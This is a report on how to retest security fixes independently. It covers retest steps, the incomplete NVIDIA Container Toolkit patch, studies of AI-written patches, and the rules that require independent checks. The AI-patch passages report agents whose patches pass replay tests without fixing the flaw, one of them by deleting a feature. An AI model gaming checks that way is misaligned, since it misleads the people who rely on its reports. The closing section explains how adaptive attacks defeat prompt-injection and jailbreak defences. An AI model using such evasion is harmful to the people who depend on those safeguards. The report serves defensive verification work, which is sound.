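This invented example shows how much a better test could matter. Suppose engineers write 1,000 fixes and 200 are bad. Sign-off catches 30% of the bad ones, a proper retest catches 80%, and good fixes always pass.

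| Test | Bad fixes caught | Bad fixes that pass | All fixes that pass | Bad share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | 60 | 140 | 940 | 14.9% |
| Sign-off, then someone else repeats the engineer's test | 60 | 140 | 940 | 14.9% |
| Retest | 160 | 40 | 840 | 4.8% |

If a share *b* of fixes is bad and the test catches a share *c* of those, the bad share among the fixes that pass is *b*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *bc*). Here the retest cuts that share by about two-thirds.

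The benefit of a retest depends heavily on how many fixes are bad to begin with. If only 3% were bad, which is close to the lowest rate in the patch records, 2.1% of signed-off fixes would be bad, compared with 0.6% of retested ones. The retest would catch 15 more bad fixes per 1,000 than the engineer's sign-off, down from 100 more in the original example, for the same amount of testing.

Organisations are most likely to overlook the second row of the table. Another person who runs the engineer's own test on the same version gets the same result. Repeating the test helps only if the engineer skipped it, misread the result or ran it on the wrong version. Those mistakes do happen, and a repeat takes little effort, but it would miss all 140 of the bad fixes that the engineer's test can't detect.

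So a retest needs an independent method as well as an independent person. Research on language models gives some idea of how the two differ. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in a model's own answer or in the user's message and measured how often the model still reached the right result. Across 14 open models not trained to reason at length, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error appeared to be the model's own. For example, a model that recovered from 80% of a user's errors would recover from about 28% of its own.

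A fresh reader seems to help less with errors that models made themselves than with the ones Tsui inserted deliberately. When he took errors that a model had made and failed to notice, and showed them to the same model as someone else's work, it caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The tests involved arithmetic, logic and facts, so they can't be compared directly with the security patches. Still, presenting the work as someone else's recovered only a few of the missed errors, whereas asking the same model to attack its own patch exposed a gap in two runs out of five.

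### The best case for the engineer

The engineer does know things that a tester doesn't. He can see that the display page, search page and export function all lack the same check when they fetch records, while an outside tester has to find each route by trial and error. He also knows which repairs would break something else.

The engineer may be the only person who can fix the underlying problem. After Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero reported serious flaws in iMessage in 2019, Apple did much more than repair each one. According to MIT Technology Review, Apple's engineers isolated the app from the rest of the phone and slowed repeated attack attempts, which can now take hours or days instead of minutes. A retest could not have produced that design, although Samuel Groß, the Project Zero researcher who analysed it, credited what Apple had learned from offensive security work.

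An engineer can also write a regression test that runs every time the code changes, long after the tester has left. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* that the tests developers add with a fix check that the attack fails, and often also record where the root cause is and how best to repair it. These tests contain more information than the original proof of concept.

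An engineer reviewing his own fix has already settled on a cause, while the expert reviewer described in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) works out the root cause again from the crash report and the demonstration. The paper describes expert review as usually reliable but slow, and warns that a patch can pass every replay of known attacks while the flaw stays reachable by another route. This is some support for trusting an expert's reading of the code over an automated attack, but it doesn't extend to an engineer's review of his own fix.

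Most of this argument supports involving the engineer in the retest. He should tell the tester what he thinks the root cause is and which parts of the code share it, ideally after she has tried to break the fix once without his theory. His knowledge doesn't make his sign-off a good substitute for her attack, except perhaps for low-stakes findings.

The engineer's regression test also stays in place, although it can miss a route it doesn't exercise, as with the Safari flaw. The engineer can widen the test by adding every attack that gets past the fix during a retest. Iranmanesh and colleagues' system does this automatically, and its final patches must block every attack found along the way.

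## How is an ordinary software fix retested?

The engineer tells the tester that he has fixed the display page of the records service. A full retest has nine steps. Repeating her original request is only the third, and his incomplete fix passes that step.

### Before the attack

She first gets the version number from each live server and checks that that version includes the fix. If a server missed the update, she reports that before going further.

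This step alone can fail a fix. In June and July 2022, Project Zero reported five flaws in ARM's graphics driver. ARM repaired them by August and published the new code. Ian Beer of Project Zero writes that when the team checked its test devices, every one that used the driver was still vulnerable because the repair hadn't reached them. A review of ARM's code alone would have missed this.

The second step is the positive control. She runs the original attack on a test server with the unrepaired version and confirms that it still returns a stranger's record. If the stranger had closed his account and the service had deleted his record, her request would fail on both versions, and the repaired version's refusal wouldn't show that the fix works. She should also request her own record from the repaired version. If that fails too, her login may have expired.

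Some attacks work only some of the time, even on the unrepaired version. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and the fix does nothing, *n* tries will all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that works half the time, one failed try is weak evidence that the fix works, but five failures in a row would happen by luck only about 3% of the time. She can estimate *p* from the control and work out how many tries she needs.

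### Replaying and varying the attack

Third, she replays the original attack, and the display page blocks it. A replay catches fixes that fail to stop even the reported attack, such as Microsoft's first patch for the 2019 Internet Explorer flaw.

Fourth, she changes details that shouldn't matter. She asks for other people's records, uses a second account, and sends the request from the phone app instead of a browser. This catches a fix that works only because of an incidental detail in the original demonstration. The display page passes again.

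Fuzzing software can generate these variations for flaws that crash a program. It feeds the program huge numbers of partly random inputs to see which ones break it. *PatchBench* used two kinds of fuzzer, for ten minutes each. One started from the original attack and followed its path through the program before branching off, and it found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw. The other explored the program more widely and found a median of four. Variants close to the original are evidently quick to find. But a fuzzer that only detects crashes would be no use on the records service, which doesn't crash when it returns the wrong person's file. A test of that service has to check who owns each record.

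### Reading the patch and searching for the same mistake

The fifth step is to read the patch and look for ways around it. The tester sees that the engineer added the ownership check to the display page's code but didn't change the function that fetches records, so any other feature that uses that function may still be vulnerable.

*PatchBench* gives an example of a repair made in the wrong place. In mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby language, the compiler sometimes packed a method's arguments incorrectly, and the program crashed later when another part tried to read them. An AI agent added a check at the point of the crash. That stopped the reported attack, but other routines read arguments too, and a similar operation on a list still caused the same memory error. The developers' patch corrected the packing.

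Sixth, she looks for the same mistake elsewhere. She lists every other feature that fetches records, which are search and export, and requests another user's record through each. Both return it, so she sends the finding back to the engineer.

The kernel failures that Liu and colleagues collected suggest checking other places that call the same code, similar functions, parallel components such as other file systems, other branches of the project, and copies that other organisations distribute. In one of their 26 cases, the main kernel already had the fix, but nobody had carried it over to one Ubuntu release. Similarly, one agency might still run its own old version of the records service.

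### Checking what the repair broke

The engineer now moves the ownership check into the function that fetches records, and all three routes reject the tester's requests. The tester's seventh step is to check that ordinary use still works. She finds that the new check blocks the nightly job that prepares customers' statements, because the job runs without a logged-in user. The engineer will have to exempt the job, and the tester will have to check whether an attacker can use the exemption.

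If a security fix stops customers' statements, somebody may remove the fix in a hurry. That is a reason for testers to do this step themselves, though they can be tempted to leave it to someone else.

Yu and colleagues describe a patch that failed in this way. PHP, a programming language for websites, has a function that lists the numbers between two values, and certain mixtures of input types made it crash. An AI tool's patch rejected those mixtures with an error message. It stopped the attack and passed all of PHP's existing tests, but PHP is supposed to accept a mixture of numbers and text. For example, counting from 9.9 towards the text "0" should give ten numbers. The developers had written a new test that expected those ten numbers, and the patch failed it.

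### Recording the result and deciding

Eighth, the tester records the software version and configuration of each server, the accounts she used, every attack and its result, and the result of the positive control. She should also list what she didn't try. If someone later discovers a leak, a reader can then tell whether she tested for it and missed it or never tested for it.

In the ninth step, she closes the finding if the control worked and every attack on the repaired version failed, and reopens it if any attack succeeded. If she couldn't tell whether the fix worked, because the server kept timing out or the control failed, the result is inconclusive and the finding stays open.

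Automated scoring can easily miss an inconclusive result. Meta (2025) released AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 flaws for testing AI repair tools, with an automated check that compares each AI-patched program with one that has a known good fix. If both programs ran out of time, Meta counted their behaviour as the same. That shortcut may be tolerable in a benchmark, but it would be a poor reason to close a finding.

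### Targeted retests and full tests

These nine steps make up a targeted retest, which starts from one finding. In a new full test, the testers start with the whole system and look for whatever they can find in the agreed time.

Some automated retests are much narrower than the nine steps. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells an automated penetration tester called AWS Security Agent. According to AWS's *Revalidate penetration test findings*, the agent logs in to the application and reruns the validation steps for each finding that the customer selects. It does not look for new vulnerabilities or test other parts of the application. AWS tells customers to deploy the fix in the environment that the original test used before they start the retest.

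The agent reports a finding as "Active" if it reproduced the flaw and "Resolved" if it could not. The documentation lists no third result for a test that didn't work. After the engineer's first repair, the records finding would very probably come back as "Resolved", since the only request in the finding now fails. AWS advises customers to revalidate after each attempted fix until the result is "Resolved".

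A revalidation leaves the original finding unchanged and links to it, which is good record-keeping because a reader can see each attempt and its outcome. AWS also recommends a full test after broad changes to an application. The second repair to the records service probably counts as a broad change, because it altered a function that the whole service uses.

Passing a targeted retest means that specific attacks failed against a specific version of the software. A full test passes when the testers find nothing serious within their scope and time, but they may not have retested the old finding. A clean full test can therefore close that finding only if the report records that someone attacked it again.

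SpecterOps notes that some organisations run a focused test of their fixes before the next full engagement, while others wait and check them during that engagement. If engagements are a year apart, waiting could leave a bad fix in service for a year, so an immediate focused retest makes more sense for a serious finding.

### NVIDIA's incomplete patch

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit lets programs in containers use the company's graphics chips. A container packages a program with its own files and separates it from the rest of the machine, called the host. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that a malicious container could bypass that separation and reach the host's files. The flaw, CVE-2024-0132, had a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. NVIDIA released a patch in September 2024. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, a talk by two Wiz researchers (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025), gives the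 repaired version as 1.16.2.

The repair was incomplete. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports that the company's researchers were reviewing the patch by October 2024 and found the remaining weakness during that review. The weakness was a race condition in which an attacker could change something after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. A container could still reach the host's files on a default installation.

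NVIDIA gave the bypass its own number, CVE-2025-23359, and fixed it in version 1.17.4 in February 2025. The Hacker News' *NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability* (2025) puts its severity at 8.3 and lists every version up to 1.17.3 as affected. Customers who installed the first patch promptly therefore spent about five months running a version that an attacker could still exploit.

Accounts differ on who noticed that the first patch fell short. Wiz, which says it withheld technical details because the patch was incomplete, credits NVIDIA's own product security team, while Trend Micro credits its own review. Yupeng (2025), a researcher with a Huawei address, posted a third report, *CVE-2025-23359*, to a public mailing list within days of NVIDIA's announcement and traced the bypass to how the toolkit handles compatibility libraries from inside the container. The case is good evidence for reviewing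 a patch again after its release, but weaker evidence that only outsiders can do so.

None of these accounts says that the original attack still worked after the first patch, and they call the new attack a bypass, so the patch would probably have passed a replay of the original. Reading the patch, the fifth step, exposed the problem, according to Trend Micro. Because the attack depends on timing, a tester would need to see it fail many times before treating the failures as good evidence that the patch worked.

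Wiz says that the second fix, version 1.17.4, addresses both flaws, while Trend Micro lists it as still exploitable if an administrator turns on an optional feature that lets the toolkit use those compatibility libraries. The statements are consistent because the feature is off by default, but a tester who closed the finding after trying only the default settings should say so. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), offers a workaround for customers who need the libraries and warns that the workaround may cause problems for some containers across different driver versions. A tester would want to check for those problems in the seventh step.

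### When an AI system writes the patch

AI systems can now write a plausible patch in seconds, and several experiments have measured how many of these patches pass an easy check but fail a harder one.

Meta tested a basic repair tool with several AI models on 113 of the simpler flaws in its benchmark. With each model, about 60% of the flaws got a patch that let the program build and stopped the original crash. Only 5% to 11% got a patch that also passed fuzzing and the comparison with a known good fix. The models were older ones, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, and the tool could change only one function.

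Yu and colleagues tried three repair systems, each with two models, on 209 flaws in 20 projects. They collected 2,952 patches that stopped the original attack and passed the project's existing tests, then ran the new tests the developers had written for the official fix. The failure rate on these new tests may slightly overstate the share of bad patches, because some of the tests require an exact error message and would reject a safe patch whose message is worded differently.

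*PatchBench* tested newer models on harder problems, giving 11 AI agents 213 flaws whose cause was somewhere other than where the program crashed. It also moved each flaw into newer code and changed the code around it, because about a quarter of the agents' patches on an older benchmark had closely resembled the developers' published ones.

The last two experiments in the table used the same 63 crashes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition. In both, people read the patches that passed every automated check. *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition, covers an agent from 2025. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) covers ten newer combinations of agent and model.

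| Experiment | First check | Deeper check | Share of patches passing the first that failed the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Program builds, original crash gone | Fuzzing and comparison with a good fix | Over 80% |
| Yu and colleagues | Original attack fails, existing tests pass | Developers' new tests | 42% |
| *PatchBench* | Original attack fails | Nearby attacks, normal inputs and existing tests | 45% on average, 39% for the best agent |
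| *SoK*, Claude Code in 2025 | Original attack fails, existing tests pass | Human review | 38% |
| Team Atlanta | Original attack fails, existing tests pass | Human review | About 20% to 40% |

Only the last two rows show a trend, because they cover the same flaws. The best combination in early 2026 had about half the error rate of the 2025 agent. The other rows differ too much in their flaws and checks to be compared.

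A patch can stop the original attack and still fail in the last column. The best agent in *PatchBench* stopped the original attack on 207 of the 213 flaws. Of those 207 patches, 33 failed against nearby attacks. Another 48 stopped every attack but changed the program's normal behaviour or broke its tests. The researchers read 18 of the 48 and judged that none had fixed the underlying flaw. A retest that only replayed the original attack would therefore have wrongly closed at least 51 of the 207 findings (33 plus 18), about a quarter.

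Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw increased the best agent's success rate only slightly, from 59.2% to 61.5%.

Two other studies covered patches whether or not they had passed a replay. Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, tested 319 AI-written patches for Java flaws and found 24.8% fully correct. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) analysed 6,080 patches for six recent flaws that needed changes in several places. Only 26.0% were clean fixes, though the company had expected more than 67%. Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed something else, and the other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw only blocked the path to the dangerous code and left that code in place.

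TechRadar's figures for patches written with correct and incorrect guidance seem to come from this study. 1Password's account matches the figure for incorrect guidance but gives 31% for correct guidance, where TechRadar gives 65%. Six flaws are too few to establish a general rate, and 1Password acknowledges criticism that its cost limits and default settings may have limited the tools' performance.

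The nine steps stay the same when an AI system writes the patch, but some of them matter more. The most common mistake in *PatchBench* was adding a narrow check near the crash, which accounted for 41 of the best agent's 81 failures. Somebody should therefore read the patch and ask where the bad data came from. Changed behaviour was the most common problem among the 145 wrong patches Team Atlanta examined. In one *PatchBench* case, an agent stopped an overflow by deleting the feature that contained it.

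### When an AI system does the retest

An AI agent can replay and vary an attack every time the code changes, which a human tester would find tedious. But a patch that passes may still be faulty. In Meta's experiment, security experts reviewed 44 of the patches that had survived fuzzing, and accepted five. The automated comparison accepted those five and seven that the experts had rejected. *PatchBench* reported better results with newer tools, but about 7% of the best agent's accepted patches still left part of the cause in place.

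Both of those checks could compare each patch with a known good repair, but a real retest of a new finding has no such repair to use. *PatchBench* suggests comparing the patched program with the unrepaired one instead, but acknowledges that this can't allow for behaviour that a correct fix is meant to change. In PHP's case, for example, the unrepaired program crashes on the input that matters, so it can't show what the correct result would be.

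Another approach is to have several agents write patches and a separate agent choose one. Team Atlanta found that this usually beat any single agent on the difficult flaws, and that three candidates were generally enough. This is a good way to get a better patch, but it can't replace a retest, because all the candidates may be bad.

Writing and checking a patch cost 1Password between $2 and $3 on average, not including the cost of confirming that the patch closed the flaw. In feedback that 1Password published, Anthropic, which made one of the two models, said that patch writing has outpaced verification. It recommended testing patches by running them, with experts as the final reviewers for now. For serious findings, it seems sensible to have the agent repeat and vary the attacks on every new version, and to have a person read the patch before anyone closes the finding.

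## Who counts as independent, and which rules require it?

An independent verifier is someone who neither made the fix nor answers to those who did. The verifier could work for the same company as the engineer or for a government. A more distant verifier usually shares fewer of the engineer's assumptions and feels less pressure to pass the fix, but also knows less about the system.

### From a colleague to a public body

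| Verifier | What they know | Who pays them | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague on the engineer's team | The code, and the engineer's account of the flaw | The team's own budget | Anything the whole team takes for granted |
| A separate internal team | The company's code, systems and past findings | The same company, through a different manager | Weaknesses the company has learned to live with |
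| The red team that made the finding | The attack, and which other attacks failed | The system's owner, by the day or by the finding | Routes unlike the one that worked |
| A new outside firm | Mostly what the owner tells them | The system's owner | Anything that takes longer to find than the contract allows |
| A public body | How other organisations have failed | Taxpayers, or fees set by law | Details its staff lack the time or access to check |

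The colleague who reviewed the first fix to the records service isn't independent, because he shares a manager and a deadline with the engineer. He probably knew the code well enough to see that search and export had the same fault, but he approved the change. He could still reasonably confirm that the new version had reached every server.

A separate internal team can be independent even though it has the same employer as the engineer. Under SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, assessors can come from inside the organisation, but they must not assess their own work or have a stake in building or running the system. Independence also depends heavily on where the reporting lines meet. If the testers and the engineer both report to a director whose bonus depends on closing findings, a failed retest costs that director money.

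Internal testers do have better access. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on trustworthy AI, says that self-assessment and independent evaluation are valuable in different ways, and that an organisation assessing its own system benefits from access to the relevant material. An internal team could read the records service's code on the first morning, while an outside firm might spend days asking for it.

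Hiring an outside firm removes the shared boss, but the owner still chooses the firm, pays it and can replace it next year. A public body doesn't need the owner's business, but it has many organisations to watch and often checks documents instead of attacking anything. The UK and US government AI institutes, however, do test models themselves.

### The original tester or a new one

The tester who found the flaw can start the retest immediately. She has her original request saved, knows what a successful attack looks like, and remembers which other attacks the service blocked. A new tester would have to reconstruct the positive control from her report. If the report is vague, he may get the control wrong and be unable to tell a working fix from a broken test.

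The tester who found the flaw may be too attached to her own attack. If she thinks of the finding as a problem with the website, she could test every page and never consider a data feed to a partner company.

The tester's own advice can also make her less independent. Testers often recommend a repair as well as describing the attack, and the EU's rules for testing banks require them to. If she recommended adding an ownership check to the display page and the engineer did exactly that, she would be judging her own recommendation as well as his work in the retest.

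The way the tester is paid matters too. A flat fee pays as much for a ten-minute replay of the original attack as for a day spent looking for variants. On HackerOne, where any bypass needs a new report, a researcher who suspects that the search feature leaks records could confirm the fix, collect the retest fee and then report the leak for a second bounty. Paying by the day avoids both problems, though it gives testers a reason to work slowly.

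Both original reporters and other testers have found incomplete fixes. Project Zero found the missing ARM driver repair by checking on flaws it had reported itself. But Glazunov found the gap in Chrome's patch for a flaw that others had reported, and Trend Micro found one in NVIDIA's repair of a flaw that Wiz had discovered. These cases can't show which kind of tester is more effective, because a fair comparison would have both attack the same set of fixes.

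Using both the original tester and a new one helps only to the extent that each catches bad fixes the other misses. In a hypothetical example, 200 fixes are bad, the original tester would catch 70% of them, and the new tester would catch 60%. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − (0.3 × 0.4) = 88%, or 176 bad fixes. If the new tester catches only bad fixes that the original one would also catch, the total stays at 140 despite the second fee.

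The original tester seems the better choice for most findings because she needs the least preparation. For a serious finding, it is worth adding a new tester and withholding the first tester's notes until the new tester has tried his own attacks.

### What the rules require of a fix

Many rules require an independent test of a whole system without requiring anyone to retest a particular fix. Of the seven texts in the table, only the payment-card standard explicitly requires testers to attack again after a repair.

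| Text | Who it covers | Who must check a fix | Deadline | Repeat attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 11.4.4 | Organisations that handle payment cards | A qualified tester who is independent of the system | Set by the company's own risk policy | Required |
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal systems | Not specified | Before installation, within a period the agency sets | Not required, but someone must test the update |
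| CMMC | US defence contractors | The contractor, an accredited assessor or the government, depending on level | 180 days | Not required, but someone must assess the repair |
| DORA and its testing rules | EU banks and other financial firms | The firm itself | None for the check | Not required |
| NIST AI RMF, MEASURE 1.3 | AI organisations that adopt it | Not specified | None | Not required |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Developers of the most capable AI models, if they sign | Not specified | None for a particular fix | Not required |
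| Illinois SB 315 | The largest AI developers | Not specified | None for a particular fix, but a yearly audit from 2028 | Not required |

### Payment cards

PCI DSS is the payment-card industry's security standard. BreachLock, a security-testing company, gives version 4.0.1, from June 2024, as the current one. WithPCI's *11.4.4 Exploitable vulnerabilities and security weaknesses found during penetration testing are corrected* reproduces the rule that a company must correct the exploitable weaknesses a penetration test finds, according to its own assessment of the risk. Penetration testing must then be "repeated to verify the corrections." An assessor later examines the test results.

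The company has a lot of control over the timing. Schellman, which carries out these assessments, says that if a company's policy allows six months to correct a low-risk finding, the assessors will hold it to six months. The original testers usually do the retest, but the standard only requires someone qualified and organisationally independent of the system, so a company's internal red team could do it.

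GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing* reads the rule narrowly, as requiring a retest only for the vulnerabilities in the original report. It says the company should fix any new ones, but that the rule doesn't require this. On this reading, whether the records service's first fix passes depends on how the finding is worded. If the finding names only the display page, the leak through export is a new vulnerability and the fix passes, but if it names the root cause, the same leak means the fix has failed. GuidePoint sells penetration tests and doesn't write the standard, but a company in a hurry would have a reason to prefer its reading.

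A scan cannot replace the retest. *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, Young's presentation for the council that runs the standard, explains that a penetration test attempts to exploit weaknesses and complements scans without replacing them. The rule on what to fix is stricter for scans of internet-facing systems, which an approved vendor passes only once the company has fixed everything with a severity score above 3.9 out of 10.

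The standard also offers a "customized approach", which lets a company meet a stated objective in its own way. The objective here is that the company has mitigated the weaknesses, and it doesn't mention retesting. A customer who wants to know whether someone attacked the repaired system should therefore ask which approach the company used.

### US federal systems and defence contractors

SP 800-53 directs agencies to test security updates for effectiveness and side effects before installing them. It doesn't specify who should do the testing, so the engineer who made the fix can do it. NIST's baselines add independent assessors for moderate- and high-impact systems, and independent penetration testers for high-impact systems. They examine the system's controls in general, so a fix made a week after they leave may not be independently checked until their next visit. An agency can set a stricter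 rule, as CMS did for penetration-test findings.

CMMC is the US defence department's certification scheme for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), a contractor that narrowly misses the standard can get conditional status while it finishes the work. It must have at least 80% of the possible score, and it can't defer any requirement worth more than one point, with one exception for encryption. The related contract rule in the Federal Register (2025) permits conditional status only at levels 2 and 3, for at most 180 days.

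Someone has to carry out a closeout assessment of the deferred items within those 180 days, or the status expires. At level 3, the government does this. At level 2, some contracts require an accredited outside assessor, and others accept a self-assessment. A contractor that assessed itself also assesses its own repairs, and a named senior executive then affirms that it complies, so the repairs are closed by sign-off.

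An accredited assessor doesn't necessarily attack anything either, because the regulations define an assessment as the "testing or evaluation" of security controls. This matters less here than it would for a penetration-test finding, because the deferred items are requirements the contractor hasn't met, not necessarily weaknesses anyone has exploited. An assessor can confirm that a contractor has written a missing policy by reading it. But if the finding was a missing ownership check, an assessor who read the code and never sent a request could miss a server still running the old version.

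The scheme is also new. The department intends to ask mostly for self-assessments in the first phase and to require outside certification for applicable contracts from the second phase, which begins in November 2026.

### European banks

DORA is the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms. It requires firms selected by regulators to undergo a red-team exercise at least every three years, according to DORA TLPT's unofficial guide, *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The testers attack the live systems behind important functions for at least 12 weeks, and most of the firm's staff don't know that a test is under way.

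The regulation requires a "replay" within ten weeks of the end of the attack, in which the testers and the firm's defenders go back over what each side did so that the defenders can learn from it. The replay isn't a retest, and most of the fixes may not exist yet when it takes place. The firm's repair plan is due later, within eight weeks of the authority's notice that both sides' reports contain the required information.

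The plan must give each finding's root cause, the proposed repair, the expected completion date and the people responsible. The authority then issues an attestation, which lists the dates of the test, the functions it covered, whether internal testers took part and which documents the authority examined. The attestation does not have to cover whether the fixes work.

A general article in DORA requires financial firms to have internal methods for confirming that they have fully addressed the weaknesses their tests reveal. The firm chooses the method and checks each fix itself. If the method is weak, the next red team may be the first outsiders to attack the repair, up to three years later.

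That seems a strange way to save money. A firm that has paid experts to attack it for three months could keep them for a few more days once the fixes are live.

### AI developers

MEASURE 1.3 of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a risk management framework for AI, calls for regular assessments involving internal experts who weren't the system's front-line developers, independent assessors, or both. A separate internal team is therefore enough. Winters and Fergusson (2023), in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, describe the framework as voluntary. An organisation could follow MEASURE 1.3 fully without having anyone retest its latest jailbreak fix.

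The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Developers who sign must use safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, and must have qualified outside evaluators, as well as their own staff, assess a model's serious risks. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none.

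Under the code, some outside evaluators also get free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They could use that access to test a repaired jailbreak, but the code doesn't require the developer to wait for an outsider's result before closing the finding.

Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit under SB 315. The state senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit requirement as unique and says the law otherwise largely follows those of California and New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also identifies the audit as the law's biggest departure from those two states.

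The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly outside audits, starting in 2028, of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Each developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties and assesses its internal controls.

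Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests that the law may mark a move from disclosure to third-party verification. The law does require third-party verification, but only of compliance, and the auditor doesn't have to attack the model. A developer that followed its own published procedure for fixing a jailbreak could pass the audit even if the fix doesn't work.

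The audit could still improve retests indirectly. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work. If a developer promised in its framework that an outside red team would retest every serious jailbreak before the finding was closed, it would have to keep that promise, and the auditor could ask for the records. A vague framework would give the auditor much less to check. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so outsiders may be able to see what the developer promised and whether it followed through.

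### Conflicts of interest

Each scheme guards against somewhat different conflicts. CMMC bars anyone who helped a contractor prepare for an assessment from taking part in that contractor's certification assessment for three years. It also requires a second qualified assessor from outside the assessment team to check the team's data. The three-year ban addresses the problem of assessors judging their own advice, which often goes unnoticed in ordinary penetration testing.

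The EU's bank-testing rules separate the people who research likely attackers from those who carry out the attack, even when both work for the same company. The researchers can't do defensive work for the bank at the same time. A firm that uses its own staff as testers needs a policy on their conflicts of interest and must hire outside testers for at least every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use outside testers. The rules also encourage authorities to keep the officials who manage a test from supervising the same firm during the test.

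Illinois's audit provision focuses on financial ties. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year, and the provision has no equivalent of CMMC's three-year bar on former advisers.

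Adding such a ban might leave too few auditors. The Illinois law calls for experience with experts in the safety of the most advanced models, and many people with that expertise have probably worked for or advised the companies that build them. In exceptional circumstances, the bank-testing rules already let a firm hire testers who fall short of the standard criteria, if it takes steps to reduce the risks. A narrower ban, covering only safeguards that the auditor helped to design or repair, would exclude fewer people and still stop auditors from assessing their own work.

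## Why do defences for AI models pass their authors' tests and then fail?

Suppose an engineer has to stop the records service's assistant from obeying instructions hidden in letters. He collects several hundred known prompt injections and trains the model to ignore them. He then reruns them all, along with the letter from the original finding, and none of them works. He has tested the fix with a static attack set, a fixed list of known attacks that are not adapted to the defence.

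Many researchers who publish AI defences test them against a fixed list of attacks. Defences that stop nearly every attack on such a list have repeatedly failed to stop adaptive attacks. In an adaptive attack, someone designs or adjusts the attack to beat a particular defence, as a determined attacker would after being blocked a few times.

### What differs from ordinary code

Databases once had a problem much like the assistant's. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form, and the program pastes it into a command of its own. Developers solved this with parameterized queries, which fix the structure of the command before adding the user's text, so the database can't treat that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why this doesn't work inside a language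 model. Ordinary language, unlike a database language, has no grammar that separates commands from data, and models learn in training to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Without that separation, most fixes train the model, or a filter in front of it, to recognise attacks. But an attacker can word the same request in practically unlimited ways, and training can cover only a sample of them.

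Training on more attacks helps, but unevenly. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on injections generated by another model. They then tested it on families of attack left out of the training. The average share of attacks that succeeded fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but on one family it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Most of the generated attacks had followed two templates, and the model had apparently learned to resist those templates better than injections in general.

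A fix can also work on one model and fail on another. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that rewording each request before it reached the model cut the jailbreak success rate from 45% to 5% on a Llama model. On a Mistral model, the rate was 50% without the defence and 60% with it, though these figures are provisional.

Models usually answer with some randomness, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next try. A hosted model can also change without notice. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes an automated attacker that needed at most 50 queries to find a reliable way past a defence on GPT-4.1 mini. The attack later stopped working on the same model, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the provider had changed something or their own test conditions had changed. Anyone who had installed a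 fix in the meantime could easily have assumed that the fix had stopped the attack.

### The same problem with image classifiers

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers repeatedly broke defences against adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection methods and bypassed all of them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and broke six completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) bypassed all thirteen defences it tested, even though their developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. The thirteen were chosen as instructive cases, so these counts don't give a failure rate for defences in general.

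The 2018 paper's title refers to a way a defence can pass a test without removing the weakness. A standard test starts with a genuine image and repeatedly calculates which tiny change would push the classifier furthest towards a wrong answer. This calculation works only if the classifier's scores respond smoothly to small changes. If a defence rounds the scores off or adds random noise, the calculation no longer shows which changes help, and the test ends without finding an adversarial example. Adversarial examples still exist, though, and a tester who searches differently can find them.

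A positive control may not catch this. The test works on the unrepaired classifier and finds nothing on the repaired one, which is also what a good fix would produce. The tester has to check that the search still works on the repaired classifier.

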